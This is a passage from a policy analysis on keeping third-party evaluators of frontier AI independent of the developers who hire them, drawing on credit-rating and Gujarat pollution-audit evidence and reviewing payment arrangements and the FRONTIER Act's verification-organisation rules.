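The objection holds for the smallest teams. If five people share a room and one of them negotiates with OpenAI, a firewall is mostly pretence. Such a team should say on the first page that it has no separation, and concentrate on the rules that need no extra staff, mainly fixed pay, the ban on side services and the log of requested changes. These rules probably do more good than the firewall.

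### Would the rules exclude the people who know most?

The shortage of experts is a more serious problem. The Frontier Model Forum notes that it is still hard to find people who can both draw out a model's full abilities and judge a specialised danger. An evaluator that excluded everyone with ties to a developer might produce an independent report that missed the danger.

The strictest rules can be limited to the person who leads the evaluation and decides its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees of a developer could work as subcontractors with a narrow technical task. They admit that the lead might then become a front for the subcontractor who does the real work. A partial answer is to make the lead sign the findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing.

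Brundage and colleagues also see universities as a source of new evaluators, since many professors and graduate students have the technical skills and could use the income. Training them would take time, and some have their own ties to developers. Until more evaluators are available, an evaluation organisation could let a biologist with old OpenAI shares write the questions about viruses, disclose the shares, and have someone who holds none mark the answers and sign the report.

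## Taking selection and payment out of the developer's hands

The hypothetical evaluator in the last example stopped selling side services to Developer A but still got 36 percent of its revenue from A. A firewall can separate the researchers from the person who negotiates with A, but A's fees help pay both of them and the compliance officer who sits in on their calls. If A leaves, the evaluator must replace more than a third of its income or shrink. Unlike a bank, it has little other income to fall back on.

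The alternative is to take away some of the powers the developer has as the evaluator's customer. Usually the developer selects the evaluator, pays it, can drop it, and decides what the evaluator can see. The table shows who would hold these powers under other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who can dismiss | Who grants access | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
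| Monitor the developer cannot dismiss | Developer, with an outside body's approval | Developer | The outside body | Developer, under a contract or order | Developers nominate lenient evaluators |
| Independent buyer | The buyer | Developer, through the buyer | The buyer | Developer, unless the buyer controls it | Evaluators do poor work that nobody reads |
| Pooled industry fund | The fund | Contributing developers | The fund | Developer | Contributors all prefer mild reports |
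| Insurer | The insurer | The insurer, from premiums | The insurer | Developer, as a condition of cover | Nobody sells the cover |
| Assignment by a regulator | The regulator | Developer, at a controlled fee | The regulator | Developer, under a legal duty | Too few qualified evaluators |
| Government evaluator | The government | Taxpayers | The government | Developer, usually by choice | Politics and secrecy |
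| Philanthropy | The evaluator itself | Donors | Donors, by ending grants | Developer, by choice | Donors leave, or developers refuse access |

The developer holds the model in every row, so access is the hardest power to move.

### When Standard & Poor's began charging issuers

Credit ratings offer a rare chance to see the effect of changing who pays. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) continued to charge investors until July 1974. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A general improvement in companies' finances can't explain why the gap closed, because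 it would have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds too.

The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that it lowered a bond's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year, which implies a bond of about $51 million. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably earned it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. This is roughly what one would expect if the fees were influencing the ratings.

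A later study of the same period, *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), is more favorable to the agencies. It found that agencies charging issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults than agencies charging investors. Companies they rated more optimistically also tended to earn higher profits later. The proposed explanation is that companies tell more to raters they hire. If so, S&P's ratings before 1974 might have been too low simply because S&P had too little information.

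Both studies could be partly right, since an issuer that pays a rater may share private information with it and also pressure it. The second study is especially concerning for AI evaluation, which depends heavily on private information. A developer that no longer hires its own evaluator may well tell the evaluator less, unless someone can require the developer to cooperate.

A new payer can also bring a new bias. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes research in which participants' ratings leaned towards their investor client's position. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who presumably would have noticed it.

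### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on reforming this kind of market comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under a court-ordered scheme dating from 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues spent two years testing a different system with the regulator's help, and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

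The old system already barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off auditors for filing false reports. But plants shopped around for auditors and paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical textile plant. At that price, many auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements they reported.

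The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 of them under the old system and put the other 233, chosen at random, under a new one with these changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool of money paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
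- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter got 35,000, and the rest got 40,000.

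#### False reports

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, whose auditors had not expected it. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of plants were within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the repeat readings showed 59 percent over it. Auditors had reported 73 percent of plants as just under the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of the permitted level, but only 19 percent of the repeat readings fell in that range. Across all the pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit.

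The new system cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement did not come just from better auditors joining the new system. Some false reporting remained. Auditors in the new system still placed 39 percent of plants just under the limit for particles, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks.

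#### Pollution

The plants themselves became cleaner. About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the gap, and the overall difference shrank to 0.11 when the researchers capped the highest 1 percent of readings.

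The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. These plants cut the most because the regulator acted mainly against large violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where the excess was slight. Honest reports made plants cleaner mainly where somebody was likely to act on them, so an honest report on a dangerous AI model may change little if nobody can delay the model's release.

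#### What the experiment can't separate

Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, so nobody can tell how much central payment contributed. Duflo and colleagues doubt that it would have worked alone. A plant that could still choose its auditor would look for a lenient one, whoever paid. An auditor whom nobody checked could take a higher fee and keep inventing numbers. Back-checks alone would have been weak too, because plants would still have hired auditors known for leniency.

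When the accuracy bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported in the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the old one. But the researchers introduced the bonus for all the new-system auditors at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have caused the increase.

Some of the package would be hard to copy for AI. An engineer can take another sample from the same drainpipe ten days later, and a second evaluator can rerun a hacking test on the same version of a model. But an opinion about whether a company might lose control of its AI agents can't be checked by repeating a measurement. The researchers also had 42 audit firms to draw on in the first year and 34 in the second, far more than the number of organisations that can credibly evaluate a frontier model.

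Still, back-checks look useful. In the earlier example, softening a report was worth $1.1 million to an evaluator, including future access, and a 5 percent chance of exposure carried an expected cost of $1 million. If random back-checks raised the chance of exposure to 15 percent, the expected cost would be 0.15 × $20 million, or $3 million, which is more than the evaluator would gain by softening the report. This would work even if the developer chose and paid the evaluator, as long as the developer had no say over the back-checks.

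### A monitor the developer cannot dismiss

Copying the settlement's Independent Monitor would be the smallest change from current practice. An AI developer would nominate an evaluator, and an outside body would approve the choice. The evaluator's contract might cover every frontier model the developer trains over three years, with a bank holding the fees from the start. Only the outside body could end the contract early.

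While the contract lasted, a harsh report could not cost the evaluator its fee. The pressure to soften reports would return as renewal approached, so a single term would be better, although the next evaluator would start out knowing less about the company. With about five possible customers, an evaluator could afford the Monitor's three-year ban on other work for the client only if several developers used the same arrangement and it could move from one to the next.

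The weak point is letting the developer nominate its evaluator. In Gujarat, an auditor that went easy on one plant became more attractive to others, and an evaluator could build the same sort of reputation among developers. The outside body could reduce this risk by choosing the evaluator or by limiting the developer to a list of acceptable ones.

A voluntary contract is weaker than the court order behind the settlement's Monitor. The contract could promise the evaluator the same access that the developer's safety staff have, with a daily penalty for delay, but a company about to launch a model worth billions might simply pay the penalty. Requiring the outside body to announce any refusal of access before the launch would help, because customers and investors could then ask the developer why it had kept the evaluator out.

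### An independent buyer with the developer's money

Under Part III of Addendum A, an Independent Consultant spent each bank's money on outside research. An equivalent buyer for AI would receive a fixed sum from a developer, decide which dangers most needed testing, hire the evaluators and judge their work. At the rough costs given by Brundage and colleagues, $3 million a year would cover two deep audits at $1 million each and two limited ones at $500,000 each. As in the settlement, any money left over should not go back to the developer.

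The Consultant had an easier job than a buyer of AI evaluations would have. The research firms mostly needed public information about the companies they rated, and nothing from the bank that paid them, whereas AI evaluators need access to the model. If the developer still arranged that access separately with each evaluator, it could give three weeks to one it liked and four days to one it didn't, and the buyer's control over the fees would achieve little.

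The buyer could also handle access. The developer would install the model on secure computers that the buyer controlled, and the buyer would decide who used them and for how long. The developer would have to cut off the buyer to punish one evaluator, which would be much harder to do quietly. But the buyer would need excellent security, and developers may be reluctant to trust it with a model after the hacking incidents of 2026.

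Few of the banks' customers read the research that the settlement funded, and its quality was disappointing. A buyer of AI evaluations could avoid some of these problems by asking insurers, hospitals or government departments what they needed to know before commissioning a test. It could also pay a bonus for results that a second team reproduced, much as the Gujarat researchers did.

Brundage and colleagues also mention that businesses in high-stakes sectors could pay for evaluations of the AI they use. A hospital would have good reason to want an accurate report on a model's medical errors, but much less reason to pay for a test of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Funding from these businesses would therefore not cover some of the most serious risks.

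### A pooled industry fund

A single buyer could also pay for evaluations with money from many developers. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each leading company pay 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. The paper cites spending of $19 billion to $100 billion per company, so each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. Even at the low end, five companies would provide about $50 million a year, enough for dozens of deep audits.

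The fund, under an independent nonprofit, would choose and pay the evaluators. It would set minimum standards for their security and experience, and rotate them so that none worked with the same developer for too long. It would also run a protected channel through which evaluators could report interference, and developers that retaliated would face penalties. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the initial funding. The Forum has some experience of this, since it initially had an outside institute run its AI Safety Fund.

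Pooling reduces each developer's financial influence over an evaluator. Suppose five developers contribute equally to a fund that pays an evaluator $5 million a year. If Developer A leaves because it resents a report, and the fund cuts every evaluator's payment by a fifth, the evaluator loses $1 million. It would lose $4 million if A were paying it directly, as in the earlier example. If a softer report makes A 20 percentage points more likely to stay, the evaluator's expected financial gain from softening it is $0.2 million with pooling, compared with $0.8 million under direct payment.

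But the evaluator's need for access can undo this. If continued access to A's models is worth another $5 million to the evaluator, softening the report is worth 0.2 × ($1 million + $5 million), or $1.2 million, which is again more than the expected penalty of $1 million. Koivula and Tlaie recognise that evaluators need enough access, and suggest secure test environments and encrypted analysis. These are good ways to protect a shared model, but they don't require a developer to share one.

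The contributors also share an interest in avoiding a finding that the whole industry's safeguards are inadequate. A fund that depends on their voluntary contributions may hesitate to commission a study that could lead to one. A compulsory levy would reduce this risk, as would a governing board on which developers were a minority.

Koivula and Tlaie take inspiration from the German inspection bodies known as TÜV. After a boiler explosion killed someone at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The association is an encouraging precedent for inspection set up by an industry itself. But a factory owner had a stronger personal reason than an AI developer has to want an honest inspection, because his own building could blow up if the inspector was wrong.

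### Insurers who commission evaluations

An insurer loses money when it underestimates a risk. Suppose it offers a developer $1 billion of cover against a disaster, and a flattering evaluation puts the chance of a full claim at 1 percent a year. The insurer charges an annual premium of $15 million, expecting to pay out $10 million a year. If the true chance is 3 percent, it should expect to pay out $30 million a year and lose $15 million. It would therefore be well worth paying $1 million for an honest evaluation.

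*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), bases its policy on this incentive. It opposes letting developers choose and pay the private bodies that certify them. It would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, so that the insurers assessing the risk would have their own capital at stake. Brundage and colleagues likewise call insurers "natural principals" for auditing services, meaning well suited to be the customer.

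In another piece, the Institute for Law & AI argues that insurance can correct for people taking too little care. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, but gets no reward for protecting them. A company that insures the whole street benefits from that protection because it pays fewer claims. An insurer that covered several AI developers might similarly pay for safety research that benefited them all.

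This is a good argument about incentives, but it depends on three conditions that may not hold. Insurers have to be willing to sell the coverage, their losses have to reflect the harm, and developers must not be able to shop for a lenient insurer.

#### The retreat from AI risk

Insurers have recently been trying to take on less AI risk. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked US regulators for permission to limit what they pay for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Another insurer, Mosaic, said the technology was too much of a "black box".

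CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* gives the underlying reason. Insurers cannot see which models their customers use or how they use them, and cannot check that the safety controls customers describe exist. So they can't tell careful customers from careless ones, or notice when someone becomes careless after buying a policy.

Insurance against hacking took about 20 years to mature, by CSIS's estimate, and insurers never developed a good way to verify customers' security. Early insurers also lacked data, because most victims kept attacks secret. The Institute for Law & AI explains that the first policies mainly covered data breaches, which state laws required companies to report. AI insurers would benefit from a similar duty to report incidents.

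Some insurers are going the other way. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that a division of Munich Re has launched AI liability cover for small and medium-sized businesses. One of its examples is a chatbot that writes faulty instructions for installing an appliance and causes a flood. Claims like this are probably frequent and small enough for an insurer to learn from. A policy covering OpenAI if its model helped cause a pandemic would not give an insurer that kind of claims history.

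Much of the retreat concerns businesses that use AI, so insurers might still cover developers. But it does expose a circular problem. An argument published in Fortune (2026) holds that independent verification would make an insurance market possible, while the case for mandatory insurance assumes that insurers would bring about good verification. Somebody would have to pay for the first evaluations before insurers were confident enough to commission their own.

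If the law required insurance that no company would sell, it would effectively ban frontier development. The government could avoid this by providing the cover itself. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory programme for developers whose models exceed a certain amount of training computation. Each developer would pay a fee for every training run based on its risk, which independent experts would help to model. The government would need expert evaluations to set the fee, but it can tolerate losses that would bankrupt a private insurer. This weakens the incentive to assess risk accurately that made insurers attractive.

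#### Harm beyond the policy limit

An insurer that has sold $1 billion of cover loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $500 billion. It has a strong financial reason to investigate accidents that cost up to $1 billion, but little financial reason to find out how much worse they could get, even though outside evaluation matters most for the largest risks.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests raising more money through catastrophe bonds, whose investors receive high interest but can lose their capital if a specified disaster happens. The bonds would raise the limit, but investors would still have no financial stake in harm that exceeds their investment.

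Developers would presumably choose their insurer, so they could look for one that asked few questions. A careless insurer would eventually have to pay more claims, which makes shopping around less dangerous than it is with evaluators. But if large claims are very rare, the insurer might collect premiums for ten years before paying one. Insurers also have little reason to publish what they find. A secret evaluation can still make a developer safer if the insurer raises the premium or refuses cover, but the public would learn only that the company was insured.

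### Assignment by a regulator

The US Senate voted for an assignment system in May 2010, after many highly rated mortgage securities had collapsed. Issuers had been able to choose which agency rated their securities. Senator Al Franken's amendment to the financial reform bill would have replaced that choice with an assigned agency for the first rating of structured finance products, which are securities backed by pools of mortgages or other loans.

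The amendment's text appears in the SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011). An issuer seeking a first rating would have to apply to a new Credit Rating Agency Board instead of asking an agency directly, and the board would choose an agency from a list of qualified ones. The board would have to consider using a lottery or rotation, and could not take the issuer's preference into account. Investor representatives would hold a majority of its seats, with at least one seat each for issuers, rating agencies and an independent member.

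An agency could turn down an assignment, but it had to explain why in writing, and the SEC would publish the explanation. The issuer would still pay, and agencies could set their own fees within reason unless the board decided to regulate fees. Every year the board would review each agency's record, including how the securities it had rated performed, and could give more work to agencies that did well. Like the Gujarat experiment, the amendment combined assignment with a reward for accuracy, but the amendment did not include random back-checks.

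Issuers could still buy extra ratings from agencies of their choice. Any public statement about a rating had to make clear whether it came from an assigned agency, which would have helped investors tell the two apart. But an issuer that disliked its assigned rating could have advertised a better one alongside it.

#### What the SEC did instead

Congress softened the amendment before it became law. Section 939F of the Dodd-Frank Act, in the U.S. Code (2010), required the SEC to study the idea for up to two years and then set up an assignment system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate". The SEC was to use the Senate's version unless it found a better one. These terms left the SEC a great deal of discretion.

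The SEC asked the public for comments in May 2011 and reported to Congress on 18 December 2012. The law firm Orrick summarises the report's options as an assignment system, changes to an existing rule, or other ways of paying agencies to be accurate. The SEC recommended holding a discussion, and its *Credit Ratings Roundtable* (2013) describes the one it held on 14 May 2013, with separate panels on assignment, on encouraging agencies to publish ratings that no issuer had asked for, and on other payment models. FindLaw's copy of the code shows that the instruction to set up a system remained in the law.

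The SEC had reasonable doubts. Issuers could continue shopping for extra ratings, and some agencies might not join. Three agencies had issued about 94 percent of the outstanding ratings on structured products, so a lottery might not have changed much. Agencies with guaranteed work might also overcharge, but if the board set fees too low, they might refuse to take part or skimp on the analysis. In its request for comments, the SEC raised the idea of paying part of the fee over the life of a security and withholding the rest if it defaulted.

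#### Assigning AI evaluators

A regulator could adapt most of this to AI. Before launching a frontier model, a developer would apply to the regulator, which would assign an evaluator from a qualified list and set a reasonable fee. The law would require the developer to provide specified access. The regulator would have another team repeat a random fifth of the tests, and it could hold back part of the fee for three months after launch in case users found dangerous abilities that the evaluator had missed through carelessness.

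Under this system, an evaluator would not get more work or better access by pleasing a developer. That makes it the most complete answer to the conflict of interest, but it needs a law, a competent regulator and enough evaluators. A biology specialist can't replace a hacking specialist, so a lottery for one kind of test might have only two or three entrants. The regulator could assign each evaluator to a developer for two or three years, to give the evaluator time to learn the developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest this approach for complicated audits.

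Developers would probably object to handing a model without safeguards to an organisation they had not chosen. They should be able to object on specific security grounds, but the regulator should decide whether to uphold the objection. Otherwise developers could easily use security objections to choose their own evaluator.

### Government evaluators

A government can also do the testing itself, as UK AISI and CAISI do. A developer cannot dismiss their staff, but it can still refuse them access to its next model. A legal right of access would remove that threat and make a government evaluator almost entirely independent of developers.

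The remaining pressure would come from the government. Ministers may want to attract AI companies or protect a national champion, and a new administration can cut an institute's budget or change its mission. Governments also buy AI for their own armed forces and offices and may prefer to keep a weakness secret. Brundage and colleagues report that governments seldom publish much about their assessments, although the British institute is relatively open.

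Governments can check each other to some extent. In July 2025 several governments, including Singapore, Japan, Canada and the UK, announced a joint exercise in testing AI agents. If two institutes tested the same model separately, political pressure on one of them would be easier to spot. Brundage and colleagues still would not rely on governments alone, because governments may lack the necessary expertise and speed.

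### Philanthropy

METR, a well-known evaluator, is funded mainly by donations, but Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. A grant also gives the evaluator no right to access an unreleased model.

Donations may be most useful for work that no developer would commission, such as repeating published tests on public models. Donors could also pay for the first years of an independent buyer or a pooled fund, until a levy or developer contributions replaced their money.

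### Finding out which arrangement works

Brundage and colleagues list most of these alternatives and think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention. They do not yet recommend any payment model and call for research instead, because there is so little evidence on how well the alternatives work and the best model for frontier AI is still unclear. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no market in which someone other than the audited party hired the auditor, so there were few real examples to study.

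Their caution about payment is justified, but there is less reason to delay changes to access and back-checks. Nearly every arrangement works better if developers cannot use access as a reward, and random back-checks would help no matter who pays.

There are too few AI developers to split into two groups and repeat the Gujarat experiment. The study of S&P suggests a more practical test. A developer would hire one evaluator as usual, a pooled fund would hire another, and both would assess the same model with the same access and time. Reviewers who did not know who had paid for each report would then judge which was milder. If the payer made no difference, there would be only about a 2% chance of the developer's evaluator being milder in at least 15 of 20 such pairs. Twenty extra evaluations at $1 million each would cost $20 million, less than half what the proposed fund would collect in a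 year from five developers at the lowest rate.

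## What laws and bills require of evaluators' independence

In early December 2026, no federal law required AI developers in the United States to hire an outside evaluator. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December. The agreement is voluntary and sets no deadline for completing the audits. The only condition on the auditor in Stan's list of commitments is that it be external, so each company can apparently still choose, pay and dismiss its own. Each company also aims to have an independent committee of its board meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. The 2003 settlement similarly used board committees to check how banks set analysts' pay, but it was backed by a court order.

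The most detailed federal proposal on evaluators' independence is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July 2026, and in September it was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, had been pushing for the committee to take it up that month. Even committee approval would not have meant much, since none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

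*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, the bill's lead Democrat, had a revised version by 4 December. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original with her, had not formally joined it. Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the July text is very unlikely to become law as it stands. Its details still matter because the revised version and a rival Senate bill rely on the same kind of private assessor, the independent verification organization (IVO).

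### The annual audit in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer is "large" if, over three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It is "very large" if, over the same period, it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Very large developers have all the duties of large ones, plus some of their own.

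Every large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, once a year, hire a third party to audit whether the developer has followed it. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results. The developer may not use an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other.

The ban on conditional payment is sensible but doesn't do much. A developer can comply by paying the auditor $1 million whatever it finds, and can still hire someone else next year. The ban removes one way to reward leniency, but it doesn't change *p* in the earlier formula, the effect of a kinder report on the auditor's chance of more work.

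The ban on financial interests could be much stronger, depending on what counts as a "financial interest", which the bill doesn't define. The ban clearly covers an auditor that owns shares in the developer. It might also cover an auditor that earns $9 million a year from the developer for other services, but a lawyer could argue that an ordinary contract is not an "interest". It is just as unclear whether free use of the developer's models counts. The ban applies to the organisations and not to their staff, and the auditor only has to list staff conflicts in its report.

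The auditor must sign the report and describe its methods. It is entitled to all the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, although the developer can limit it to reading documents on the premises and restrict its notes. Within 30 days of getting the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary. The developer presumably writes that summary itself, as it does for the outside tests in a system card. The text is inconsistent about what the government receives. One clause requires only the redacted report, while another requires an unredacted copy of anything the developer redacts for publication.

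The audit's larger limit is that it checks only whether a company followed its own rules, so a company with undemanding rules could pass easily.

### Licensed verifiers for the largest developers

To address this, the bill requires each very large developer to retain an IVO, which assesses whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the IVOs. The standard requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the size and probability of each. This leaves a lot of room for judgement. Two honest IVOs could easily disagree about whether faster medical research outweighs a small chance of helping someone make a biological weapon, and a dishonest IVO could pass off a biased assessment as the same kind of disagreement.

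An IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. That is better than the usual practice today, in which the developer sees the draft first and sometimes has to approve it. Section 5, which contains the IVO rules, doesn't forbid an IVO from showing the developer a draft first, so some informal bargaining could continue. Still, a developer could not keep a report it disliked from the government. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it planned to fix any problems, and the IVO would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the plan was adequate.

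If an IVO concluded that new information overturned an earlier finding, it would have to report that within seven days. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. That power would give an IVO's warning backing similar to that in the Gujarat experiment, where honest audits reduced pollution mainly at plants where the regulator was likely to act on them.

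The developer would have to give its IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. Refusing could cost up to $1 million a day, and if a company preferred to pay, the Attorney General could also ask a court to order access. The IVO would have to describe any important limits on its access in the report, so a developer could no longer punish its evaluator by quietly cutting its access. But only the IVO that the developer has retained has this right, so an IVO that loses the contract also loses its access.

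#### How an IVO gets and loses its licence

Each applicant would submit a plan for assessing developers, name its subcontractors and show that its staff are qualified. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the whole plan was adequate and that the applicant had shown that it was independent of the AI industry.

The bill leaves most of the definition of independence to regulations, which the Under Secretary would have to issue within 180 days of enactment. The regulations would have to cover conflicts of interest, require reports on IVOs' funding and revenue, and make IVOs audit the independence of their own staff and leaders. Developers' duty to retain an IVO would begin no earlier than a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with capacity to take a client. If the regulations took the full 180 days and the first licence followed at once, the duty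 could begin about 18 months after enactment.

An IVO must be independent of an industry whose largest companies are its customers, and the regulations would have to address that conflict. An IVO with five equally large clients and no other income would get 20 percent of its revenue from each, above the 10 or 15 percent at which other professions often see a threat to independence. The Under Secretary could require IVOs to earn money elsewhere. An IVO could also rely on donations and charge developers nothing, since the bill requires a developer to retain an IVO but has no rule on fees.

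The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence on finding that an IVO's plan was misleading, that the IVO had not followed it, or that the IVO had lost its independence. Most unusually, an IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. It could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer was to blame for not making it.

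This exception gives an IVO a strong reason to put bad news in writing. Stock analysts around 2000 had no comparable reason, because they rarely lost the right to practise over a "buy" that turned out badly. The exception could also encourage IVOs to protect themselves by listing every conceivable problem, and developers would struggle to pick out the serious ones.

### How the bill compares with the settlement

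The next table compares the July text with the 2003 settlement's main protections for the people the banks paid to check on them or to give customers a second opinion.

| Protection | 2003 settlement | FRONTIER Act, annual audit | FRONTIER Act, IVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Regulators had to accept the Monitor; a Consultant chose the outside research | Developer chooses | Developer chooses a licensed IVO |
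| Payment | Bank paid the Monitor customary rates; regulators approved the Consultant's fee | Developer may pay, but not according to results | No rule on fees |
| Dismissal | SEC staff had to approve the Monitor's dismissal in writing | No rule | No rule |
| Side services | None from the Monitor during the review or for three years afterwards | No explicit rule; a ban on financial interests | Left to regulation |
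| Disclosure | General warning on bank research; analysts' ratings published quarterly | Staff conflicts and how the auditor manages them | Funding reports, under future regulations |
| Publication | Monitor's findings stayed confidential | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Summary and redacted report within 30 days; officials can challenge redactions |
| Oversight | Regulators settled disputes; a court order stood behind them | Government receives the report and can seek fines | Licensing, revocation, repeat assessments and a yearly GAO report |

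The FRONTIER Act does better on publication because it would make redacted IVO reports public. If a federal or participating state official thought a redaction went too far, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review it. The IVO would have no formal right to challenge a redaction, though it is the party most likely to notice a misleading one.

The worst gap concerns dismissal. Section 5 covers licensing, access, reports, penalties and lawsuits, but it has no rule on how a developer may end an IVO's contract. A very large developer must always have some IVO, which already improves on today's position, but it could replace one after a harsh report without getting anyone's approval or announcing why. The Under Secretary may be able to fix this, since the bill allows any other rules reasonably necessary for overseeing IVOs. One such rule could deny a licence to any IVO that signs a contract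 the developer can end without the government's permission.

It is also odd that the bill's explicit rules on money apply to the less important review. The bans on financial interests and on payment for results are in the clause on annual audits, and section 5 has no equivalent for IVOs. A developer could hire one organisation for both jobs and pay it two fees. The bill doesn't settle whether this would count as a financial interest, which would bar the organisation from doing the audit.

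#### Immunity from lawsuits

The settlement protected the Independent Consultant from most lawsuits, and the FRONTIER Act gives IVOs broad immunity too. People harmed in an AI catastrophe could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

There is good reason for some liability protection. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, explains that open-ended liability discourages evaluators from entering the field. A single disaster could cost far more than any IVO owns.

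But the immunity mainly helps an IVO that was too lenient. It covers claims over losses from a catastrophe, which people would bring against an IVO that had missed or excused a danger. It apparently doesn't cover claims by a developer that lost sales because of a harsh report. An IVO would therefore have more reason to fear a lawsuit from a rich client it had offended than from members of the public it had failed to protect. Adding protection for reports made in good faith would correct this with little downside.

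Section 5 forbids an IVO from knowingly misleading anyone in its reports, but the section's fines apply only to developers. The penalty for an IVO would be the loss of its licence, under the licensing rules that section 3 requires. The bill therefore relies almost entirely on that penalty to keep IVOs honest.

### State laws and the European code

The July bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside audits. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. States therefore could not have added the rule on dismissal that the bill lacked. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objected to this limit on states and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers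 to report violations. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique of the bill, says more precisely that employees could report incidents through the bill's confidential channel but would have no job protection afterwards. Someone at an IVO who saw a manager soften a report would have the same problem. Trahan's revised version drops the override of stronger state laws, as do the two other main bills of December 2026.

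SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, requires less than a federal audit would. Large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must report how much outside evaluators took part in assessing each new model. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach. This disclosure might embarrass a company into hiring an outside evaluator, but it would not make the evaluator independent.

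Connecticut has gone further with IVOs than any other state, according to AI Frontiers. A law it passed in spring 2026 created a multiyear pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. An IVO's certificate would give a company some protection if it were sued, though not complete protection. The July FRONTIER Act probably would not have blocked the pilot, because a voluntary certificate imposes no duty on developers. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

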